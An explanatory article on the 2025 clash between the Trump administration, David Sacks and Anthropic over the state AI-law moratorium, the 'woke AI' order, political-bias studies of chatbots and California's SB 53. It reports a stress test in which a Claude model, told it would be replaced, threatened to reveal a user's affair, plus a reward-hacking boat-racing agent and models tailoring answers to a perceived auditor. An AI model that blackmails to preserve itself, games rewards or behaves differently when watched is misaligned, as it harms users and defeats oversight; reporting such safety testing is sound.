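# David Sacks, the Trump administration and Anthropic: the 2025 dispute over "woke AI" and regulation

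## The people, the company and the fight over state AI laws

In 2025 the Trump administration and the AI company Anthropic fell into a public dispute over who should regulate AI, and how much. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, and his allies accused Anthropic of siding with the Democrats, promoting "woke AI" and using fear of AI to win rules that would hurt smaller competitors. The administration uses "woke AI" to mean models that it says put left-wing ideas, especially about race and sex, before accuracy. Anthropic denied the accusations and said it disagreed with the administration on only a few policies. The dispute intensified in October but had begun that spring, with a bill in Congress that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years.

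Before joining the White House, Sacks was a Silicon Valley venture capitalist and a host of the technology and politics podcast *All-In*. In 2025 he was special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and the press called him the "AI czar". Axios' *New AI battle* described his philosophy as unwinding federal safety work and letting the AI companies "cook".

Anthropic makes the chatbot Claude and competes with OpenAI and Google to build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which take a great deal of computing power to train. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. Its founders left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at the end of 2020. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice president of research and had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario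 Amodei of Anthropic*, he said the founders left because they expected AI systems to keep improving as companies spent more on computing power and data, with serious effects on the economy and national security, and did not think OpenAI's leaders were taking the dangers seriously enough. Jack Clark, another founder and a former technology journalist, runs the company's policy work.

Sacks later made famous the charge of "regulatory capture". Strictly, the term means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees, but in this dispute it was used more loosely for a large company seeking rules that burden its rivals more than itself. A company with billions in revenue can pay for the testing, paperwork and lawyers a new law requires, while a startup with ten employees may not be able to. Vice President JD Vance had raised this suspicion at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February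 11, 2025. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to remarks reprinted in the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025). He also suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might just want to crush their future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author has a fiancé at Anthropic. Vance did not single out Anthropic, but his description fitted the company, which was already arguing for AI legislation.

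### The ten-year moratorium

A federal law "preempts" state laws when it overrides them on the same matter. Congress often does this by writing a national rule that replaces the state ones. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked the state rules without replacing them.

Section 43201(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1*, the tax and spending package that Trump named the One Big Beautiful Bill, would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The ban would have reached well beyond chatbots, because the bill defined an automated decision system as any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and so materially influences or replaces a human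 decision. That would include software that ranks job applicants and, on a plain reading, much ordinary credit scoring. States could still have enforced provisions that carried criminal penalties. They could also have kept laws whose main purpose was to remove obstacles to AI, as long as those laws put no special requirements or fees on it.

The moratorium would have let states pass AI laws but not enforce them, and Senator Maria Cantwell pointed out in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that few states would then bother. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and an opponent of the measure, listed what the states stood to lose: Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, Utah's requirement that businesses disclose when a customer is dealing with AI, Tennessee's ban on unauthorized copies of a performer's voice, and parts of the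 privacy laws of 17 states. In California alone, The Markup (2025) counted more than 20 laws that would become unenforceable and 30 pending bills under threat. Most of Cantwell's list dealt with deepfakes, rents, discrimination and privacy, and very little of it with the catastrophic risks that Anthropic worries about. This largely explains who later fought the moratorium.

The number of state bills was also the best argument for the other side. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more proposed. A developer sells the same model everywhere, so it must either satisfy the strictest state or build separate versions. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, said in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025). The White House argued, Axios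 reported, that fifty sets of rules would cause chaos and slow innovation. On this view, startups would suffer most because they have the least money for compliance, and any slowdown would help China. The trade association TechNet added that a pause would give Congress time to work out a national framework.

Nothing in the House text obliged Congress to use that room, though. Startups were also not the only ones who agreed with Sacks on the moratorium. It was the top priority of Microsoft and Meta, two of the biggest companies in the industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). This does not refute the argument about compliance costs, since a rule can help both startups and large companies. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that big AI companies want regulation and small ones pay for it.

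### Amodei's essay and the federal standard

Amodei opposed the measure in a *New York Times* guest essay on June 5, 2025. He acknowledged that its supporters had understandable motives, including avoiding a burdensome patchwork of state laws and competing with China, but he called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" (quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*). He thought AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that nobody could say what it would look like in ten. He argued that if Congress blocked state rules without a federal plan, the country would have neither state rules nor national ones.

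Amodei's essay opened with one of Anthropic's own stress tests. Researchers gave a Claude model access to a user's emails, some of which alluded to an affair, and told the model that they would soon replace it. The model threatened to forward the emails to the user's wife unless the user dropped the plan. Amodei added that it did this only in the experiment. OODA Loop's *Anthropic C.E.O.: Don't Let A.I. Companies off the Hook* reproduces these opening lines.

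Amodei proposed a federal transparency standard in place of the moratorium. AI developers would have to adopt and publish policies for testing their models, set out how they planned to reduce the risks, and disclose what they had done after the tests to make sure a model was safe. Until that standard existed, states could pass similar narrow transparency laws, which it could then supersede. In June 2026, Amodei said Anthropic had asked only for disclosure because the risks were still too poorly understood at the time, and detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers.

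Amodei accepted preemption. Like the moratorium's backers, he disliked a patchwork of state laws, but they disagreed about whether Congress should write the national rule before blocking the states or after. Both sides had reasonable fears. Congress had passed very little on AI, so a ten-year pause could easily have meant ten years without regulation. The backers could answer that, with nearly a thousand bills pending, the states would settle the matter long before Congress acted.

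Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* replied within days with an early version of the capture charge. The magazine argued that skepticism is warranted whenever the head of an established firm asks for more regulation, and that Amodei's plan would leave Anthropic with less competition. The argument has some merit. Amodei wrote that Anthropic already published its safety studies voluntarily, so a law that made everyone do so would have been a small burden for his company and a larger one for more secretive rivals. Whether it would also have hurt startups depends on whether small developers were exempt, which became a serious question with SB 53, the California law of that September.

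### The defeat in the Senate

The House passed the bill with the moratorium in it by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said she had not known about the moratorium and had thought she was voting on taxes, energy and border security, MeriTalk reported. She later said she would not vote for the final bill if it still contained the moratorium.

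The Senate could not adopt the House text unchanged. Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass by simple majority, and Senate rules bar such bills from including provisions that are mainly not about the budget. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of funding. States would have had to observe a "temporary pause" on AI regulation to stay eligible for additional federal broadband funds, according to Inside Privacy. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted this version, but many Republicans objected because it put popular internet grants at risk as well as their states' AI laws.

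Cruz then made a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of four Republican senators who had openly opposed the measure from the start. They cut the pause to five years and exempted some state laws, including ones on children's online safety and on the use of a person's image or likeness. Cruz said that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". Blackburn withdrew from the deal within a day and joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. Early on July 1 the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1, with Cruz voting in favor. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed the wider bill, cast the only vote against the amendment.

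Anthropic has cited that margin ever since. It shows that opposition to the moratorium was not limited to Democrats, but it is a poor measure of how many senators disliked the idea. After the deal collapsed, Cruz proposed adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, and the votes were counted only because Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, Axios (2025) reported. By then, a Republican who favored the moratorium had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. The House had passed a version of the moratorium six weeks earlier, and its supporters there promised to try again.

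Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, had both backed the measure, so the vote was a defeat for them too. Anthropic probably played a small part in it. On June 27, seventeen Republican Governors (2025), including Sarah Sanders of Arkansas and Brian Kemp of Georgia, asked congressional leaders to strip the clause. They praised the rest of the bill and Trump's aim of American AI dominance, but defended their own states' laws on deepfakes and disclosure. Inside Privacy also reports opposition from 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) adds unions, consumer and civil rights groups, and religious organizations to the list of opponents.

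Blackburn's reversal was decisive, and the reasons she gave did not involve Anthropic. She said the compromise could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that she complained on the Senate floor that Congress had failed to pass online privacy and deepfake bills while the states had acted. That is close to Amodei's point about the missing federal rule, but Blackburn had been fighting over children's safety online independently. Cruz blamed China, California's governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups that he said wanted "to mandate woke AI". Anthropic is not among the names in Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*.

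Anthropic could offer a voice from inside the industry. When the head of a leading AI company said that narrow state laws were tolerable, it became harder to claim that they would ruin American AI, which may have reassured a wavering senator. Private lobbying may have done more. Still, the governors and Blackburn had their own reasons and constituencies, and the provision probably would not have survived their opposition even if Amodei had kept quiet.

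### The charge of siding with the Democrats

The essay probably affected Anthropic's standing in the White House more than it affected the vote. It added to grievances that predated the moratorium. Before the 2024 election, Amodei had urged people in a Facebook post to vote for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, as "the steadier hand". The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, found the post and reported that he had donated extensively to Democrats. It also noted his caveat that he was not speaking for Anthropic and would look for common ground with whoever won.

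Fortune (2025) lists the "feudal warlord" remark among Amodei's public criticisms of the Trump administration, but TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, dates it to before the election. Amodei was therefore talking about Trump as a candidate, not about anything the administration had done, though that would not make a president's staff forget the remark.

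The hiring is stronger evidence than one man's opinion because it was the company's decision. Two people familiar with the matter told The Information that Anthropic hired several former Biden staffers in early 2025, which annoyed Trump officials working on AI. In June the company nearly hired a Republican for its top government relations job, but it called off the hire and promoted Sarah Heck, an employee who had worked in the Obama administration. Clark later said another person would join under Heck as the main contact in Washington, but declined to give that person's party.

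The Biden administration had ordered AI companies to run safety tests and share the results with the government before releasing new models. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Anthropic then hired people from the Biden administration and campaigned for laws that would make companies disclose their safety tests. A Trump official could reasonably suspect that Anthropic was trying to bring back the Biden policy.

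Amodei's absences added to the same suspicion. He was missing from the dinner that Trump gave in early September for the heads of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other technology companies, as Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* noted. This is the weakest item on the list, because his absence could have been Trump's choice or his own.

In October, Amodei (2025) answered the charge in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that Anthropic, like every major AI company, had hired both Republicans and Democrats, and that its advisory council included senior officials from Trump's first administration. He had attended an energy and AI summit in Pennsylvania with Trump and talked with him there, and other Anthropic executives had gone to White House events on health care and AI education. The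 company had praised the administration's AI Action Plan, and in July it had won a two-year defense agreement worth $200 million. It had opposed only one provision of the One Big Beautiful Bill.

The events are a fairly good answer to the complaint about absence. The reply on hiring is weaker, because the statement includes no numbers or names and omits the Republican whom Anthropic decided against hiring. The phrase "a single provision" is accurate only for that one bill, since Amodei had also criticized the administration's policy on exporting AI chips.

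That disagreement over chips is nevertheless the best evidence against the charge that Anthropic was working for the Democrats, whose positions it did not reliably share. Anthropic backed Trump's push for more energy production and took the same side as seventeen Republican governors on the moratorium. It wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China, while Sacks was a vocal supporter of looser ones, and Amodei cited Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley as allies. Anthropic was criticizing the White House from a more hawkish position on the issue that Amodei called the real risk to American leadership in AI.

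## The order against "woke AI" and the evidence on Claude's political bias

On July 23, 2025, three weeks after the Senate struck out the moratorium, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order set rules for which large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, federal agencies could buy. In it, Trump described "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the most destructive ideologies that can enter a model. He defined DEI to include suppressing facts about race or sex, but also using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

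He gave three examples and named no company. In the first, a major model had changed the race or sex of Vikings, the Pope and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. That was Google's Gemini, in February 2024. In the second, a model had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. In the third, a model had told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order presents the second and third examples as coming from separate models, but both closely match complaints about Gemini from the same weeks, and nothing in the list points to Claude.

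### What the order and its guidance require

Agencies may buy only models built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

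The order applies only to federal purchases, so Anthropic remained free to sell any model it liked to everyone else. Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. A federal vendor can meet the duty to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), its specifications or its test results. A generous reading would let a company build in a viewpoint as long as it documented it, though that is hard to reconcile with the demand for nonpartisan tools. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems.

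If a vendor breaks the principles and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the contract allows the agency to end the agreement and charge the vendor for decommissioning the model. The order does not cap that charge, which could be large where an agency has built the model into its other software.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, had 120 days to issue guidance and took 141. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by OMB's director (Vought, 2025), required less than the tone of the order suggested. Agencies seeking a language model must request the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, user guides, and a channel through which users can report biased outputs. An agency that wants more can ask for system prompts, details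 of content filters and the results of bias tests. It can also ask about changes the developer made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal government. As worded, this includes changes made to comply with state AI laws, which the administration had just failed to block.

New contracts must contain these requirements, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures. They need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and before extending them at the latest. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encouraged agencies to follow the guidance there too. The memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

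The exception for existing contracts matters because most of the big developers, including Anthropic, already had contracts. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, called the exception a "massive loophole" and criticized OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Hickok's organization had joined a complaint to OMB alleging that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, violated the order by producing conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial talking points. Kratsios had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". According to Hickok, the administration had not imposed any by late March 2026 and was expanding its use of Grok. Hickok's organization is a party to the complaint, but this account suggests that the order had worked mainly as a paperwork requirement.

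### Intentions and answers

The neutrality rule depends on what developers *intentionally* encode, and testing a model's answers cannot show whether a left-leaning tendency was intended. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a study for the conservative Manhattan Institute, found a slight left-leaning tendency even in base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as chatbots. Chatbots leaned further left. Rozado thought this could happen unintentionally, for instance if the people who rate a model's answers during training follow prevailing cultural norms or guess at what their employer wants.

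To prove a breach, an agency would need to look at instructions and training criteria, and Anthropic has published some of its own. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that Anthropic has rewarded in Claude's training since early 2024, well before the order. One is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. Anthropic chose which traits to publish, so the list doesn't rule out others, but it is the only direct evidence here about intent, and it weighs against the charge.

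In October 2025, when Sacks accused Anthropic of trying to "backdoor Woke AI", Amodei rejected the claim that its models were "uniquely politically biased", but wrote that no company's model is fully balanced in every reply. The charge of bias is stronger if it does not single out Claude. A company in a liberal city shapes the character of a chatbot that many people ask about politics, and the chatbot's answers lean the way the company's staff probably do. A conservative could object to that even if Claude were no more biased than ChatGPT.

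### Comparing a model's words with those of politicians

One of Rozado's tests compared the models' vocabulary with that of politicians. He compiled two lists of 1,000 two-word phrases from speeches in Congress between 2010 and 2022. One held phrases that Democrats used far more than Republicans, such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and the other held phrases that Republicans favored, such as "southern border" and "balanced budgets". Each model then wrote thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures. Rozado calculated how far the model's use of the phrases was from each party's, and found that all 20 chatbots were closer to the Democrats.

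The method's results for a million articles from 48 news outlets correlated strongly (0.80) with independent ratings of the outlets' politics. But as Rozado acknowledged, "domestic violence" and "health insurance" may simply be more common in everyday English than "fiscal year" and "marine corps". RightwingGPT, an experimental model deliberately trained on right-wing data, used the Republican phrases only slightly more than the Democratic ones, which suggests that the scale may be skewed slightly to the left.

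Rozado therefore combined this score with three others: the slant of the models' policy recommendations, their tone toward 290 public figures, and their results on three political quizzes. In the overall ranking from least to most biased, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came sixth of 20, and Rozado called its left-leaning tilt moderate. Two other Claude models came eighth and thirteenth. OpenAI's GPT-4o was seventeenth, and two versions of Gemini were last.

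Amodei said that Anthropic's main model was less biased than models from most other major providers. That is accurate if one compares each company's leading model, since Claude ranked as less biased than those of OpenAI, Google and Meta. The five models ahead of Claude were Grok, which Amodei did not mention, and four small models that anyone can download. His summary is less convincing if one compares each company's least biased model, because Google and Meta each had a small model ahead of Claude. Rozado also warned that a different mix of methods might produce a different ranking.

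### Asking people to rate the answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, political scientists at Dartmouth and Stanford, put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes one answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. It supported abolishing the death penalty on the ground that human life is always valuable, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and people saw it as left-leaning.

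On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. People perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Anthropic's were seen as leaning left but ranked somewhere in the middle, according to Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*. Amodei was therefore right that the study gave "no reason to single out Anthropic".

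This approach measures whether Americans feel that a chatbot is lecturing them, which is presumably what the administration cares about. It cannot measure accuracy, which the order demands along with neutrality. Hall conceded that people may find an accurate answer slanted or an inaccurate one neutral.

Grok did much worse here than in Rozado's ranking. Hall reported in *AI's Political Architecture* that when the researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025, Americans rated Grok the most left-leaning of all, despite Musk's campaign against "woke" AI. This suggests that the intentions of a company's owner do not determine the slant of its model.

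Amodei left out some less favorable evidence. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) compared how 18 models answered questions about Joe Biden and Trump before the 2024 election. Most favored Biden, and the preference was significantly stronger in the Claude family than in OpenAI's GPT models. Those versions of Claude are long out of date, but the finding shows that conservative critics had some evidence of bias.

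### Paired prompts

Anthropic's own test, from November 2025, checks whether a model gives the same quality of help to both sides. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of one prompt that asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and another that asks it to argue that the Act weakens healthcare. If the model answers the first with three detailed paragraphs of evidence and the second with a few bullet points, the pair gets a low score. Each answer might look acceptable alone, but the difference between them reveals a preference. If both answers are equally thorough, the pair passes, regardless of what opinion the model would give of the Act.

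Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. Anthropic considered these four about equal. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The company also counted how often the models acknowledged opposing views and how often they refused to help. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, but only in 46% of cases. Claude refused in 3% to 5% of cases, and Grok almost never did.

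Hall, who advises Meta on unrelated matters, compared having Claude do the grading to letting students mark their own exams, and added that models' judgments of bias often differ from those of Americans. Anthropic had anticipated part of this criticism and had GPT-5 grade a sample. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The models disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was polite but evaded the request, while Claude failed them.

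Hall's point still stands after these checks, because two AI models can share a blind spot. The comparison was also uneven, because Claude and Grok ran with their makers' system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Claude's prompt included new instructions to be even-handed. The test covered only single replies, mostly about American politics. Still, Anthropic is unlikely to have rigged the ranking, since two competitors placed ahead of Claude.

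Fortune (2025) described the publication in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI". Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) noted that OpenAI had released its own bias results a month earlier. The order may have had more effect through this kind of pressure than through its contract terms. Vought's guidance, issued four weeks after Anthropic's post, gave "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of the evidence that vendors could supply.

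### The tests of 2026

The most widely noticed independent test came from the *Washington Post* in June 2026. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put the Stanford study's questions to six newer models and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The left-only share was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek, 40% for Grok and 7% for Gemini. Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI ranked in the same order as in Anthropic's test, although the *Post* used a different method and a reporter scored the answers.

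The 43% figure depends heavily on how the *Post* ran its test. The *Post* limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second opinion, and Anthropic objected that people do not use Claude that way. In a replication on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, Claude gave left-only answers 38% of the time under the *Post*'s conditions, 16.7% without the word limit, and 9.3% without any of the *Post*'s instructions. The share fell to zero when the replication also left out questions on which one side's supposed position had little support among its own voters, such as whether the United States should conquer new territory.

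A model can present both sides and still recommend the same party's position every time, so the replication tested for that as well. On the remaining questions, 81% of Claude's answers were even-handed overall and about 16% were center-left. For GPT-5.5, 67% were at least somewhat left of center. AI models graded these answers too, and one of the graders was from Anthropic, but the results fit the older studies in showing that Claude leans mildly left, and less so than its best-known competitor.

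Other measurements from 2026 make it hard to be more exact than that.

- *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left on three different instruments, but that their answers shifted a great deal when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican. Part of what a test records may be the model's guess about who is testing it.
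- Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) covers about 148,000 texts on 107 issues in Swedish politics. Claude and the other models favored no party and usually landed near the middle. Only Grok stood out. The middle in Sweden is not the middle in Texas, and a developer selling one model worldwide cannot match both.
- In a benchmark by the company Vetto, which tests among other things whether models hold their position under sustained argument, Grok came first, Claude next and Gemini last. Gemini had been the most balanced model in the *Post*'s test.
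- The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from an automated news site, reports that Anthropic scored its Claude 5.5 models at 99% in October. The site's own small test, with a judge from outside Anthropic, found two of them even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs.

Nearly all these tests use a blank account, which ordinary users do not have. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people asked ChatGPT the same questions with its memory of earlier conversations on and off, just before the 2026 midterm elections. With memory on, the answers moved slightly toward each user's party, by a tenth of a standard deviation. The project did not test Claude, but if other chatbots adapt in the same way, a single figure for a model's politics will describe fewer and fewer of the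 conversations people have with it.

### The government as a customer

The government was buying Anthropic's products while officials complained about the company's politics. The $200 million defense agreement of July 2025 was for prototypes of advanced AI for national security. Anthropic also offered Claude to federal agencies for $1 through the General Services Administration, which buys for them. Claude was already in use at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and, through partners such as the software company Palantir, on classified networks. This suggests that few purchasing officials thought Claude too "woke" to use, but it doesn't establish that Claude met the neutrality principle, because OMB had not yet told agencies how to check.

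Administration officials had a different complaint about Anthropic's limits on the use of its models. In September, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* that the company had turned down requests from contractors working for federal law enforcement agencies. Its usage policy prohibited domestic surveillance, which limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Claude. Two senior officials, speaking anonymously, said this had deepened the administration's hostility. The restrictions also caused a practical problem, because in some cases Claude was the only leading model cleared for top secret work.

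The officials suspected that Anthropic enforced its rules selectively, according to its politics. Their concern about the wording was reasonable, because Anthropic did not define "domestic surveillance", whereas OpenAI prohibited only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implies that legal monitoring by the police is acceptable. A vague rule lets a company approve requests from agencies it likes and refuse others. But the report contains no example of Anthropic doing so, and it describes the restriction as having "long been in effect". Anthropic declined to comment.

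One official complained that the policy amounted to a moral judgment about how law enforcement agencies do their jobs. Anthropic did make that judgment, openly, in its terms of use. The executive order did not apply to the policy, because the order's two principles concern a model's answers, not the purposes for which a vendor will sell it. Unlike the dispute about political bias, this one concerned something Anthropic had clearly done on purpose. In 2026, a similar refusal led to a far more serious conflict with the Pentagon.

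## The regulatory capture charge of October 2025 and Anthropic's reply

On September 8, 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat. Officials were complaining that same month about the company's limits on surveillance. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. That bill would have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do about safety. The state senate passed the final version of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8, and it became law on September 29, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back it, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

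### Who has to do what under SB 53

The law sorts companies by computing power and revenue. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A startup that builds its product on Claude or adapts a downloaded model is normally outside the law, however much it earns, because a frontier developer must itself have used that much computing power. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

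Suppose three companies have each trained a model above the threshold. One had revenue of $50 million last year, another $600 million and the third $7 billion, roughly Anthropic's annualized revenue in October 2025.

The $50 million company must publish a short report with each new model. The report gives the company's website and contact details, the model's release date, languages and types of output, and its intended uses and any restrictions. The company must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against safety staff who report it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than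 $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come about in one of a few listed ways, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon.

The $600 million and $7 billion companies have all these duties and several more. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them and protect their models from theft. They must review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days. With each new model they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, and they must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about 0.17% of the $600 million company's revenue and 0.014% of the $7 billion company's. The section on fines covers only large developers, so the $50 million company would not face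 them.

SB 53's revenue threshold exempts a company with $50 million in revenue from the framework and the fines, but not from the basic report, the incident reports or the whistleblower rules. Amodei therefore overstated the exemption when he wrote that the law "is written to exempt any company with an annual gross revenue below $500M". The remaining duties are light, though, and few companies that small could afford to train a model the law covers without very rich investors.

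Legislators had eased the bill's demands on companies before Anthropic endorsed it. To meet objections, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the revenue exemption to protect startups.

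### Clark's essay

Jack Clark first delivered his essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* as a speech at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, and published it in his newsletter that October. Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he wrote, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He meant that developers grow these systems more than they design them, and do not fully understand the result.

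Clark based this view partly on tests in which Anthropic's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had shown more signs of awareness of its own situation. He also cited a 2016 experiment at OpenAI, in which a program trained to get a high score in a boat-racing game never finished the race. It drove in circles, crashed and set its boat on fire, because it scored more points that way. He thought developers still had trouble specifying what they actually wanted. He added that AI tools were starting to write parts of the code for their successors. He called himself an optimist about the technology's progress and people's ability to control it, but also "deeply afraid".

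Clark proposed little policy in the essay. He wanted AI companies to listen more to labor groups, religious leaders and the public, and he urged people to force the companies to share data on whatever worried the public, such as jobs, mental health or misaligned models. He did not mention SB 53 or propose licensing developers. In one line, though, he wrote that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". Clark wanted transparency rules in place before such a crisis, but a critic could take the line to mean that Anthropic was waiting for public fear to build support for the regulation it wanted.

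### A week of posts

Sacks quoted the essay on X on October 14. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. TechCrunch, in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, interpreted this as an accusation that Anthropic was scaring people into passing laws that would benefit it and overwhelm smaller startups with paperwork.

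Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* in The Decoder. In a conciliatory reply on X, he wrote that working with startups had taught Anthropic that simple rules could help the whole industry, especially with a threshold to protect small companies. He compared disclosure to the labels on food and medicine, and said the federal government was the best place to require it. He said Anthropic had supported SB 53 because it was light and would produce evidence for federal rules. He also offered to work with Sacks.

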